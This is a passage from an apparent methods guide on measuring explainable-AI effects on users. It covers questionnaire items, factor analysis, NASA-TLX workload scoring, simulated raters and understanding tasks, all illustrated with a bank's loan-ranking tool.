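A double-barrelled item contains two statements but allows only one answer. Warren and colleagues used a trust item saying that the app is very reliable and that the user "can count on it to be correct all the time". An officer whose tool is right on 16 of 20 applications might agree with the first half and disagree with the second. The bank should split such items in two.

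A leading item assumes something the study is supposed to find out. *Explaining AI Without Code* used the item "I feel confident in relying on the model's outputs after receiving explanations". People who would have relied on the model anyway can agree with this, and their agreement then looks like an effect of the explanations. The study concluded that explanations had improved confidence, although every participant received them, so there was no comparison group.

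Researchers include reverse-worded items to catch people who agree with everything. On a five-point scale, they subtract the answer to a reversed item from 6 before adding the result to the other scores. Warren and colleagues reversed an item with "I am wary of the app", but wariness isn't quite the opposite of trust. An officer can rightly be wary of the tool's rankings of self-employed applicants and still be confident in the rest. Adding "not" to an ordinary item is also risky, because people in a hurry overlook it. The bank could use "I had to guess which applications to check by hand", which reverses the meaning without a negative.

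This item also helps the bank estimate how much of each answer is noise, which it couldn't do with only one item about choosing which applications to check. Cronbach's alpha can't be calculated for one item, since the formula divides by the number of items minus one. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) make the same objection to measuring predictability with a single slider. One item may be valid, but without others to compare it with, researchers can't estimate how closely it follows the opinion they want to measure. The bank could instead ask the same officers again a week later, but writing three or four items about its main idea is easier.

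### Answer options, timing and attention checks

The bank also has to write labels, called anchors, for the answer options. In early tests, some of Schuff and colleagues' participants described themselves as neutral but chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4. The researchers then labelled all seven points, using earlier research to choose labels about equally far apart. The even spacing makes averages easier to defend, but the labels can still confuse people. For example, some people might reverse the order of "do not agree" (point 2) and "somewhat disagree" (point 3). The bank could ask a few officers to put its labels in order before using them.

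Officers can answer after each application or once at the end. Answers after each application show which lists fail, and officers don't have to remember 20 lists. But five items after each of 20 applications would mean 100 answers, and repeatedly rating whether they know what to check may lead officers to check more. Answers to the five items may also largely overlap. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, participants rated several qualities of explanations in 30 scenarios, and scenarios that scored well on one quality usually scored well on most of the others. A reasonable compromise is to ask one item after each application and the rest at the end. The bank's analysis must then account for the fact that 20 answers from one officer are less informative than one answer from each of 20 officers.

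Attention checks identify people who answer without reading. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* used an instruction to select "Neutral", and discarded 30 of 4,320 ratings because participants missed it. Someone who picks the middle option for every item will pass this check, but an instruction to select "Disagree" would catch them. Warren and colleagues used four attention checks and asked participants to pick out the app's five features from a list of ten. They excluded ten people who failed more than one check, and another who gave the same response on every trial. The bank should set its exclusion rule before it sees the results, so that it can't choose one that favours its list.

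### Piloting and testing the structure

A pilot shows whether people understand the items as the researchers intended. Schuff and colleagues used a written form of cognitive interviewing, in which 20 people restated each item in their own words and explained their answers. As a result, the researchers removed 15 of the 40 items, then tested the revised items on five more people. The bank should pilot its items the same way with a few officers, revise them and test them on different officers.

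Once the wording is settled, factor analysis can show whether the items belong together. It assumes that a few hidden opinions, called factors, produce people's answers. An item's loading on a factor is how strongly answers to that item depend on the factor. If two items depend on the same factor, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they depend on two different factors that correlate at 0.5, they should correlate at only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The analysis searches for the factors and loadings that best reproduce the correlations between all the items.

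In an exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the answers to propose which items belong together. In a confirmatory analysis, they fix the grouping in advance and check how well it predicts the correlations in new answers. They need new answers because a grouping chosen to suit one set of data will fit that set partly by luck.

### The Feature Understandability Scale

The developers of the Feature Understandability Scale followed a published ten-step procedure and then added a confirmatory analysis:

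| Stage | Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | None | A first draft, with some items adapted from other questionnaires |
| Interviews | 6 experts | New items, and definitions of words such as "feature" |
| Focus groups | 5 lay people in two groups | Clearer wording, with 32 items left |
| Pilot | 89 lay people | Shorter items and simpler words, with 28 items left |
| Exploratory factor analysis | 720 people | 8 items for numerical features and 9 for categorical ones |
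| Confirmatory factor analysis | 720 other people | A test of the same grouping on new answers |

Each of the 1,440 people in the last two stages rated three of nine features from medicine, hiring and lending, including body mass index, debt and recruitment strategy. Numerical and categorical features need different questionnaire items because people have to understand different things about them, such as whether a given amount of debt is high or low and what the categories of recruitment strategy are.

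Of the 28 items, 22 applied to numerical features and 20 to categorical ones. The researchers removed items that loaded weakly on every factor or strongly on more than one, but these rules eliminated only two numerical items and three categorical ones. They made most of the later cuts by judging which items overlapped, so another team could have produced a different scale.

Both forms of the scale have two factors. The first is about understanding the feature and how someone measures it, with items such as "I know what this feature measures". It has five items in the numerical form and six in the categorical form. The second has the same three items in both forms, and concerns the feature's relation to the outcome. The researchers then compared this grouping with a simpler one in which all the items follow a single factor:

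| Measure of fit | Target | Numerical, two factors | Numerical, one factor | Categorical, two factors | Categorical, one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | At least 0.90 | 0.989 | 0.865 | 0.991 | 0.935 |
| SRMR | At most 0.08 | 0.034 | 0.185 | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| RMSEA | At most 0.08 | 0.092 | 0.320 | 0.079 | 0.211 |

CFI measures how much better the grouping fits the data than a model in which the items are unrelated. SRMR is roughly the typical gap between the predicted and actual correlations. RMSEA also measures misfit, but adjusts for how simple the grouping is.

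Two factors clearly fit better than one, but the numerical form missed the researchers' target for RMSEA. They argue that RMSEA is often too strict for small models and for questions with five answer options, and that SRMR is more trustworthy here. Their argument is fair, but they made it after seeing the result. They had also treated three ratings from one person as coming from three people. When they kept one rating per person and repeated the analysis on 500 random selections, the median RMSEA was 0.089 for the numerical form and 0.081 for the categorical form, so both narrowly missed the target.

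A more serious problem is that the second factor's items are about whether the feature is important to the outcome, whether the model should use it and whether its influence is fair. Someone can understand a feature and still object to it. The researchers had rejected a focus group's suggestion to cover fairness because they thought fairness wasn't part of understanding, but the final scale includes the item "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome".

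This matters if the bank averages all eight items. Suppose officers know exactly what "postcode" means but think the tool shouldn't use it. They answer 5 to the first five items and 1 to the last three, for an average of 3.5. "Account activity" would also average 3.5 if officers were unsure what it meant (3 on the first five items) but thought it mattered (4, 4 and 5 on the rest). The bank needs to reconsider using "postcode" and to rename or explain "account activity", so it should average the two factors separately.

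The scale also measures only what people believe they understand. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, described it as a measure of "users' understanding". The current version changes this to "users' perceived understanding".

In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether using the scale leads to better explanations. They trained one model on the five most informative features in a dataset, and another on the five that people found most understandable from a longer list of informative features. Some participants rated explanations from both models on a general questionnaire, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Others saw explanations from both models and picked the more understandable one, and they chose the second model's significantly more often than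 chance. The questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough, since it covered several qualities besides understandability. But it is also easier to express a slight preference by choosing between two explanations than by rating each one, and the study doesn't show which of these reasons explains the different results.

### The Perceived System Predictability scale

Schuff and colleagues' scale measures how well users feel they can predict what a system will do. The researchers started with 60 items and cut them to six with the help of six experts, 25 lay people and a statistical analysis of 200 people's answers. One remaining item is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give".

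The researchers tested whether scores on this scale differ between more and less predictable systems, a test that the Feature Understandability Scale lacks. Each of the 200 participants saw one of five versions of a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The researchers made some versions more predictable than others by changing how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. Scores differed in six of the ten comparisons between versions, and the other four were mostly between versions that differed only a little. This is good evidence that the scale responds to what it is meant to measure. A similar test of the bank's items would give some officers lists with a deliberately misleading certainty line.

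The evidence for the scale's structure is weaker. The researchers designed the scale in three parts: whether users have seen enough of the system, whether it behaves consistently, and whether they can predict it overall. But scores on the three parts correlated at about 0.9, and a single factor fitted about as well as three, so studies using the scale should normally report one average. The researchers also chose the final six items and tested their structure on the same 200 people, which probably makes the fit look better than it is. Alpha was 0.96 in that study and 0.87 in a second one with 200 new people and a different system. Some of that drop is expected because the five versions in the first study were designed to produce widely different scores, and a wider spread tends to raise alpha.

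In the second study, participants watched a program classify 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and then predicted how it would classify new ones. They also completed a broader six-item scale covering transparency, understandability and predictability. In a statistical model that included both scales, along with trust and several other factors, only the narrow scale was related to how many predictions people got right. Schuff and colleagues take this as support for measuring predictability specifically. However, scores on the two scales correlated at 0.86, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the narrow scale's simple correlation with correct predictions was only 0.05. The study is therefore weak evidence that a narrower scale is more sensitive.

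### What adaptation does to a scale

Some adaptations of existing questionnaires are very small. Warren and colleagues kept all eight satisfaction items and only replaced the system's name with "app". Even small changes like this need proofreading, because their printed item about knowing how to use the app is missing a word.

*Explaining AI Without Code* made larger changes, rewording the satisfaction items to be about "the trained model". Its 20 participants were half machine learning novices and half experts. Their median answer was 5 for usefulness and accuracy and 4 for every other item. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between novices and experts, or between people who saw three explanations one after another and people who saw them together. Alpha was 0.74, compared with 0.86 in the original report. With only 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.88,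 which is too wide to show whether the new wording made the answers less consistent.

The study also adapted ten items from a trust questionnaire, and these had an alpha of 0.60. The low alpha is not surprising, because the items covered four topics, including familiarity with similar systems and willingness to rely on this one. One of the new trust items was about whether explanations make it easier to decide when to trust the system, which is almost the same as the last satisfaction item. A correlation between satisfaction and trust would come partly from this overlap.

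Poor documentation can make an adapted scale almost impossible to interpret. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people use a simulated loan approval system with different kinds of explanation. The seven "explainability" items printed in the paper are nearly word for word the first seven items of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. But Sunny credits them to a framework by Nauta and colleagues, which is a list of properties that explanations should have, not a questionnaire. Sunny also says the items cover correctness and coherence, but none covers either.

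The answer scale has five points in the methods section but seven in the appendix. The best-rated explanations averaged 4.15, which is high on a five-point scale but close to neutral on a seven-point one. The results table uses five points, so that is probably the correct number. Researchers combining results from the satisfaction scale would probably miss this study because it never names the scale.

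### Specific or comparable

General items allow results to be compared across tasks, but the more closely an item fits one task, the harder such comparisons become. A hospital can't use an item about checking loan applications by hand, and neither can another bank if its officers check every application.

The bank could combine both approaches by giving officers the eight satisfaction items exactly as published, followed on a separate page by four or five items of its own. Putting the published items first keeps the bank's questions from influencing the answers it wants to compare with other studies. The bank's 192 officers are too few for the kind of factor analysis described above, since the Feature Understandability Scale's developers cite a recommended minimum of 300 people and used 720 for each analysis. The bank should therefore report its own items individually, calculate alpha only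 for those about the same idea, and publish the exact wording so that other banks can reuse them.

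## Measuring the mental work an explanation demands

An explanation can be correct and still take more attention than it saves. If bank officers have to puzzle over a list of three features for every application, and the list rarely changes what they do next, their effort brings little benefit. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), an expert interviewed about explainable AI described having "30 plots slapped down" and ending up "overwhelmed and angry at the AI".

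Researchers use the term workload for what a task demands of a person, as that person perceives it. They usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 10% of the papers at CHI 2024, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it. Researchers who study explanations use it less consistently. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 20 papers that assessed mental load, only five of which used NASA-TLX.

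### Six ratings and fifteen choices

In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland started from people's ratings of ten possible sources of workload in 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations. The finished questionnaire has six subscales. Each is a line divided into 20 equal intervals and scored from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The table shows invented answers from one credit officer who has just worked through 20 applications.

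| Subscale | What the officer rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance | How well they did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
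| Effort | How hard they had to work to do that well | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed they felt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total** | | **260** | **15** | **820** |

The weights come from a separate step, in which the officer sees all 15 possible pairs of subscales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the task's workload. A subscale's weight is the number of times the officer picked it. This officer picked mental demand in all five of its pairs and never picked physical demand.

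The weighted score is the sum of the last column divided by the sum of the weights:

820 ÷ 15 ≈ 54.7

Raw TLX skips the weights and averages the six ratings:

260 ÷ 6 ≈ 43.3

The weighted score is higher because mental demand, which the officer rated highest, counts for a third of it but only a sixth of raw TLX. Physical demand widens the gap because its low rating reduces raw TLX but doesn't count in the weighted score.

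The gap between weighted and raw scores can be as large in real studies as in this invented example. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) had seven people complete the full procedure after reading a chart. Their scores averaged 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without. A reader who compares a weighted score from one study with a raw score from another could mistake that gap for a difference between the tasks, so a report should always state which score it gives.

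### Whether to collect the weights

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo then asked participants to fill in a second NASA-TLX, rating the work of completing the first. The median time for the first questionnaire was 156 seconds with the paired choices and 81 seconds without them. Median frustration with it was 70 with the choices and 40 without. These figures come from only seven and ten people, but clicking through 15 pairs one at a time is plausibly frustrating.

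Pahr and Di Bartolomeo still favour collecting weights, because they show which sources of workload mattered to each person. It is doubtful that the weights make the score better at detecting differences. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, examined 550 studies that used or reviewed the index. In the 29 that compared the two scores, raw TLX was sometimes more sensitive than the weighted score, sometimes less and sometimes equally so, and Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick".

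The bank has another reason to choose raw TLX. Suppose another officer gives the same six ratings but weights time pressure at 5, performance at 4, mental demand at 3, effort at 2 and frustration at 1. That officer's weighted score is 46.7 instead of 54.7. If the three-feature list changed which sources of workload officers thought important, the bank's groups could have different weighted scores even if their ratings were the same. Anyone who wants the weights can collect them once, at the end, and publish them separately.

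### Cooking eggs with and without explanations

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for a system's best settings by trying some and learning from the results. In their "Eggsbert" study, 213 people adjusted a simulated egg cooker with six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude. An AI system recommended slightly wrong values, and participants had five attempts to correct them and produce a perfect soft-boiled egg.

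Each participant cooked three eggs without an explanation, then three more with an explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people to each of three explanation formats: a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. All three showed which settings were worth adjusting and which to leave alone, and the rules and text also gave a range of values to try. Participants filled in NASA-TLX after each set of three eggs.

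Participants cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without explanations and 54% with them. Across all three formats, mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 and effort from 64.3 to 57.7, and both changes were statistically significant. Overall workload, measured by Raw TLX, hardly changed, from 44.8 to 44.1. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that explanations had helped without adding to overall workload.

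The raw scores probably hide a real drop, as the averages for the people who saw rules show:

| | Without explanation | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 64.1 | 59.4 |
| Physical demand | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| Temporal demand | 27.9 | 26.1 |
| Performance | 33.8 | 53.1 |
| Effort | 60.8 | 54.5 |
| Frustration | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| Raw TLX as printed | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| Raw TLX with performance reversed | 48.4 | 41.6 |

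The printed raw scores are the averages of the six numbers above them. Averaging is correct only if a high performance rating means poor performance, as on NASA's original scale. Here it almost certainly means good performance. The researchers describe the rise as people experiencing their performance as "significantly better", the answer options ran from "very low" to "very high", and participants did cook far more perfect eggs. Averaging therefore added their sense of success to the workload score, which cancelled out nearly all of the improvement on the other subscales.

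Subtracting the performance ratings from 100 before averaging fixes this. Raw TLX for the rules group then falls by almost 7 points instead of 0.4, and for all participants it falls from 49.0 to 42.6. Leaving out performance also gives a drop for the rules group, from 44.8 to 40.5. Testing whether the corrected drop is statistically significant would require the individual answers. The finding that explanations did not raise workload still holds after the correction, and explanations may even have lowered it.

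This mistake is easy to make because performance is the only subscale that runs from good to poor. NASA warns in its instructions that the order "has been confusing for some people", and Pahr and Di Bartolomeo suspect that it confused some of their participants too. The bank should print "0 = perfect" and "100 = failure" at the ends of the line. It should also publish all six averages, as Chakraborty and colleagues did, because nobody could have spotted the problem from the index alone.

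Even the corrected result doesn't prove that explanations reduce workload. Participants always cooked the eggs without explanations first, so they had practised on at least three eggs before the explanations began. The researchers varied the eggs so that nobody could reuse settings, but people could still get used to the cooker and its feedback. A group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much of the drop in workload came from practice.

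The explanations also saved the participants some work by narrowing down what to try. The bank's list shows which features affected a ranking but not what the officer should do about them, so it can save less effort.

The title's claim that format "does not matter" is also stronger than the evidence supports. With 71 people per format and a standard deviation of about 16 points, a comparison of two formats has at least 80% power only for differences of roughly 7.5 points or more in raw TLX. The study could easily have missed smaller differences.

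### More detail for breast cancer clinicians

Adding detail to an explanation step by step might show when it becomes tiring. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tried this in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* with 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, who classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then went through four stages with an AI system, with ten images in each.

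After each stage, they rated how mentally demanding the task was and how stressed they were, both on five-point scales. The table shows the estimated average for the first AI stage and the change from that average at each later stage.

| What the AI system showed | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis only | 1.71 | 1.07 |
| Also the probability of each diagnosis | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Also the suspected location of the tumour | −0.18 | +0.39 |
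| Also areas of high and low confidence | −0.11 | +0.21 |

Only the rise in stress when the system showed the tumour's location was statistically significant (p = 0.015). In Rezaeian and colleagues' table, mental demand was slightly lower with the most detailed explanation than with the diagnosis alone, and the difference was not significant. This doesn't support their claim that the most detailed explanation "resulted in increased mental demand".

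The result for stress is fragile as well. The researchers made six comparisons, so a strict correction would require a p below about 0.008. Every clinician also saw the stages in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images could have caused the rise. Stress then fell at the last stage, which had the most detail, so the amount of detail can't fully explain the rise. Even the most stressful stage averaged only about 1.1 on a five-point scale, which is low whether the scoring starts at 0 or 1.

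The mental demand figures can't show that detail adds no mental work, either, because each estimate is uncertain by about 0.3 points in both directions, judging by the published p values. The researchers took only two questions from NASA-TLX, so the ratings aren't NASA-TLX scores. The original also has no separate subscale for stress, which is one of several feelings covered by its frustration subscale.

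*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) avoided order effects by assigning each of 279 people to only one condition. Participants played a game in which they walked to a workstation while an AI agent tried to work out which one they were heading for and bring the right tool. Some could always see which workstations the agent still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and the rest couldn't see it. NASA-TLX scores showed no extra workload from the display, but the display didn't improve performance either.

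If the groups were about equal in size, the study had 80% power to detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations, so a large increase in workload is unlikely. But an explanation that takes no extra mental effort still isn't worth adding if it achieves nothing, so a bank that looked only at the workload result might wrongly judge its list a success.

### Objections to the index

The most common complaint about NASA-TLX is that it combines different kinds of things into one score. Time pressure comes from the task, frustration is a feeling, and performance is partly a result. According to HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the original publication reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability and no test of whether the items form one scale. Hart, quoted by Kuo and colleagues, replies that the subscales tend to correlate because they measure aspects "of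 the same underlying entity".

That is a reasonable argument for using the index as a summary, but not for reporting it alone. In the egg study, mental demand and effort fell while time pressure barely changed. Kosch and colleagues, whose criticism Pahr and Di Bartolomeo discuss, warn that a combined score can hide such patterns. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo answer that testing every subscale separately requires a correction for multiple tests. The bank can address both concerns by naming mental demand in advance as its main workload measure and treating the index and other subscales as background. A list of reasons is most likely to affect mental demand.

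This choice makes small differences harder to detect, because individual subscales vary more between people than the index does. In the egg study, the standard deviation was about 26 points for mental demand and about 15 for raw TLX. With 64 officers per group, the bank could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points in mental demand. It would need nearly 300 per group to detect a 6-point drop like the one in the egg study.

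Another objection is that NASA-TLX measures the whole task, not just the explanation. An officer's 70 for mental demand covers reading the application, checking the figures and making the decision, so a single score can't show how much of the demand came from the list. But if two groups of officers work on the same applications and only one group sees the list, the difference between their average scores estimates the list's effect. Officers who saw no explanation can still answer every NASA-TLX item, which they can't do on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

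The comparison measures only the list's net effect. Suppose reading the list adds 10 points to mental demand, but knowing where to look in the application removes 10. The two groups would then have equal scores, just as they would if the list had no effect. Educational psychologists distinguish between load from the material itself and load from the way it is presented, but NASA-TLX doesn't separate the two. The bank could partly separate them by testing two layouts of the same list. Because the content would be identical, any difference in scores would come from the presentation.

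Some researchers drop the physical demand item because it seems out of place in a study of people at desks. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), for example, physical demand was no higher after complex conversations with a chatbot than after simple ones. But dropping the item changes the score. For the officer in the first table, the average rises from 43.3 to 50.0, although the officer's experience is the same. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo accept that leaving the item out can be sensible in an isolated comparison of two designs, but point out that the results are then no longer comparable with other studies. Answering it takes an officer a few seconds, and the bank can still calculate the five-item average as well.

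### One question about mental effort

The educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced a much shorter measure in 1992. After a task, people rate their mental effort on a single nine-point scale, from "very, very low" to "very, very high". *An Open Platform for Research about Cognitive Load in Virtual Reality* (2022) describes a similar questionnaire with a second item on the task's difficulty.

The Paas scale is quick enough to use after every application, so the bank could see whether effort rises with particular lists, such as those containing "account activity". A single NASA-TLX at the end can't show this. The Paas scale also avoids NASA-TLX's problems with reversed performance ratings and an irrelevant question about physical demand.

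But a single rating doesn't show where the effort came from, and people may have different things in mind when they give it. NASA's manual reports that NASA-TLX scores varied substantially less between people than single ratings of overall workload did. However, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo cite research by Hendy and colleagues suggesting that one rating gives a good estimate. The bank could sensibly use the Paas item after each application and NASA-TLX once at the end. Averaging each officer's 20 Paas ratings would also reduce the noise.

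### Forecasting workload with simulated users

Asking people how much workload they expect from an explanation can't replace measuring it, although predicting it would be easier. In one experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people predicted that using an AI chatbot for simple tasks would reduce mental effort by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, but ratings from other people who did the tasks showed a reduction of 0.62. Officers who have only heard about the bank's list could be similarly optimistic.

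Kuo and colleagues propose having AI agents estimate NASA-TLX scores instead, an approach they call Synthetic TLX. They recruited 162 people to draft an email, shop on a website or solve a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did three versions of their task: an ordinary one, a more complex one and a badly presented one. AI agents then estimated the scores for the same tasks.

The best estimates came from agents that Kuo and colleagues told to imagine being human and to carry out the task before rating it. For the chatbot task, these agents' average ratings correlated at 0.834 with people's. Because that correlation covers all six subscales, an agent would achieve part of it just by rating computer work as more mental than physical. The overall scores are more informative, and the table converts them to averages from 0 to 100.

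| Task | Rated by | Ordinary | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Email | Agents | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| Website | Agents | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| Chatbot | Agents | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The agents correctly rated both harder versions above the ordinary one in every task, but their scores for the email and chatbot tasks were far too low. Kuo and colleagues brought the agents' ratings closer to people's by rescaling them, but rescaling requires ratings from people.

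Rescaling also can't fix ratings that are in the wrong order. People found the badly presented website more demanding than the more complex one, but the agents rated the more complex one as more demanding. One likely reason is that product names on the badly presented site appeared only when the pointer was over a picture, a fault that annoys people but that the agents overlooked. The agents also reversed people's order for the email task, though the difference between people's two averages there was not significant.

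The bank would mostly want to compare two designs of its list, such as one with weights and one with plain-language reasons, and the agents got this kind of comparison wrong. None of the tasks tested explanations of an AI system's output, either. The bank could still use simulated officers to find obvious burdens in a draft, such as a feature name that readers have to look up in a separate guide. Kuo and colleagues present the method as a way to improve designs before testing them on people, not as a replacement for those tests.

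### When low workload means nobody read the explanation

An explanation can seem to take little effort because many people ignore it. Suppose reading the list adds 12 points to an officer's mental demand score, but only a quarter of the officers read it (these numbers are also invented). The group's average rises by 3 points, which the bank's study would almost certainly miss. The bank would then report that the list takes no extra effort, which would be true mainly of the officers who didn't read it.

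Workload can also fall because people stop checking the tool's output. An officer who sees three plausible features may stop examining the application and accept the ranking. This takes less thought than deciding without an explanation, so the officer will truthfully report lower mental demand. But the officer needed to do that thinking on the four applications in 20 that the tool gets wrong.

Higher mental demand may therefore be a weak sign that people are paying attention. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, people with more accurate recall tended to report higher mental demand, but the correlation was only 0.13, so differences in recall accounted for less than 2% of the variation in mental demand. The bank can't tell from an officer's workload rating whether they read the list.

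A study has to check directly whether people read the explanation. After the final application, it could show officers six features and ask which three were on the list they had just seen. It could also hide the list behind a button and record who presses it, as Amitai and colleagues did with their agent's beliefs. However, a press shows only that someone opened the explanation, and the button may change how people use it. One person in their pilot interviews saved the button for when they needed it, although there was no penalty for pressing it. Answer times can help too, since half a second is too short to read three features.

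The bank should compare all the officers who were given the list with the group that saw no list, and report the share who remembered the features next to the result. Dropping the officers who fail the check could make the list look more tiring than it is, because those who read everything carefully may find any task more demanding. If nine in ten remember the features and mental demand is no higher than in the group without a list, the bank has fair evidence that the list is easy to take in. If only two in ten do, the bank still doesn't know how much work the list demands of someone who reads it.

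## Measuring answer time and accuracy

The bank has to test whether officers understood the three-feature list, because a workload rating can't show this. The test consists of questions with right answers, and the bank records how many the officers get right and how long they take.

### Three kinds of question

In a simulation task, the user predicts the system's output from the input and the explanation. In a verification task, the user sees an output and judges whether it fits the input and the explanation. In a counterfactual task, the user judges whether the output would change if one input changed. The table shows all three tasks for an invented applicant who earns £32,000, owes £14,000 and has been in the same job for two years. The tool's list contains debt, income and years in the job.

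| Task | Question for the officer | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | "Will the tool put this application above or below the approval line?" | The tool's ranking |
| Verification | "The screen shows this application above the line. Is that where the tool put it?" | The tool's ranking, which the bank has reversed on screen for half the applications |
| Counterfactual | "The tool put this application below the line. Would it still be below if the debt were £6,000?" | A second run of the tool with the lower debt |

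Some researchers use a counterfactual task. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 participants had to change one feature of a wine or a mushroom so that an AI model would classify it differently. They did worse at this than at simulation, which is predicting the model's output.

The bank also has to decide whether officers can see the explanation while they answer. If they can, the score partly measures reading. For example, a list saying that all three features counted against the applicant would reveal the answer to the simulation question. If officers study some lists first and then predict rankings for new applications without them, the score measures what they have learned about the tool. The choice can change the result. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people predicted significantly less accurately when they had to remember a decision tree than when they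 could read it, but found no such gap for a list of weights.

### Predicting the tool or judging the applicant

A user's accuracy in predicting the system's output is different from their accuracy in making their own decisions. The tool is right about 16 of the bank's 20 test applications. An officer who correctly predicts all of the tool's rankings and copies them scores 20 out of 20 on simulation but only 16 out of 20 on lending.

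Officers can also do fairly well at simulation without knowing anything about the tool. Suppose they judge each application for themselves and are right 70% of the time, while the tool is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, both will be right on 56% of applications (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong on 6% (0.3 × 0.2). The officers' answers would therefore match 62% of the tool's rankings, and they would seem to have predicted them.

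Something similar may have happened in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023). The 207 participants predicted whether a model would put a person's income above or below $50,000, and got about 80% right from the start. The study used only cases that the model classified correctly, so general knowledge about who earns more was often enough. The bank should include applications that the tool gets wrong, because on those an officer who relied on their own judgement would match the tool only 30% of the time.

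Better decisions don't prove that people understand the system. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss three earlier experiments in which incorrect explanations made people perform worse with an AI system. Those experiments measured joint performance, so the explanations may have changed how much people relied on the AI rather than how well they understood it. Simulation scores can help explain why lending improved or didn't, but they can't replace lending accuracy as the bank's main measure.

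### Recipes and medicines for aliens

Researchers can exclude prior knowledge by inventing a subject that nobody knows anything about. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people choose meals or medicines for aliens using rules that supposedly came from a machine learning system. For example, a rule might be that a grumpy alien on a rainy day wants dairy or vegetables. An on-screen dictionary defined every category, and each question was about a different alien, so participants had no reason to apply what they had learned from the last one.

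The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary three kinds of complexity:

- **Size.** The explanation had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line recommended 2 or 5 categories of food or medicine.
- **New concepts.** It used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions. The researchers either defined each combination under a new name or spelled it out wherever it was needed.
- **Repeated terms.** Each condition, such as "rainy", appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

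The researchers tested each kind with both meals and medicines, for a total of six experiments, and recruited 150 people for each experiment. Every participant did simulation, verification and counterfactual tasks, answering 12 or 18 questions in all. The researchers recorded the time and accuracy of each answer. Participants rated the difficulty of each question from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard) before learning whether they were right.

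The analysis covers only 367 of the 900 people recruited. Almost all the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules, and a bank with less practised officers might find larger effects.

The table shows how much each change added to the time taken to answer correctly. For each change, it gives one estimate from the meal experiments and one from the medicine experiments. The estimates are unlabelled because the paper's text and tables consistently contradict each other about which is which.

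| Change to the explanation | Seconds added |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| One more category per line | 1.6 and 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 and 6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 and −13.0 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 and 1.9 |

Each new concept added about six seconds to answer time, while the effect of repeating terms was too small to distinguish from zero. Lage and colleagues conclude that developers should worry less about repetition and more about length and new concepts. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer but could skim past lines that didn't apply.

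More surprisingly, people answered faster when the rules spelled concepts out, even though this made the lines longer. The researchers suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. The bank could test this on its own list by comparing "debt payments above 40% of income" with "high debt burden" defined elsewhere on the screen.

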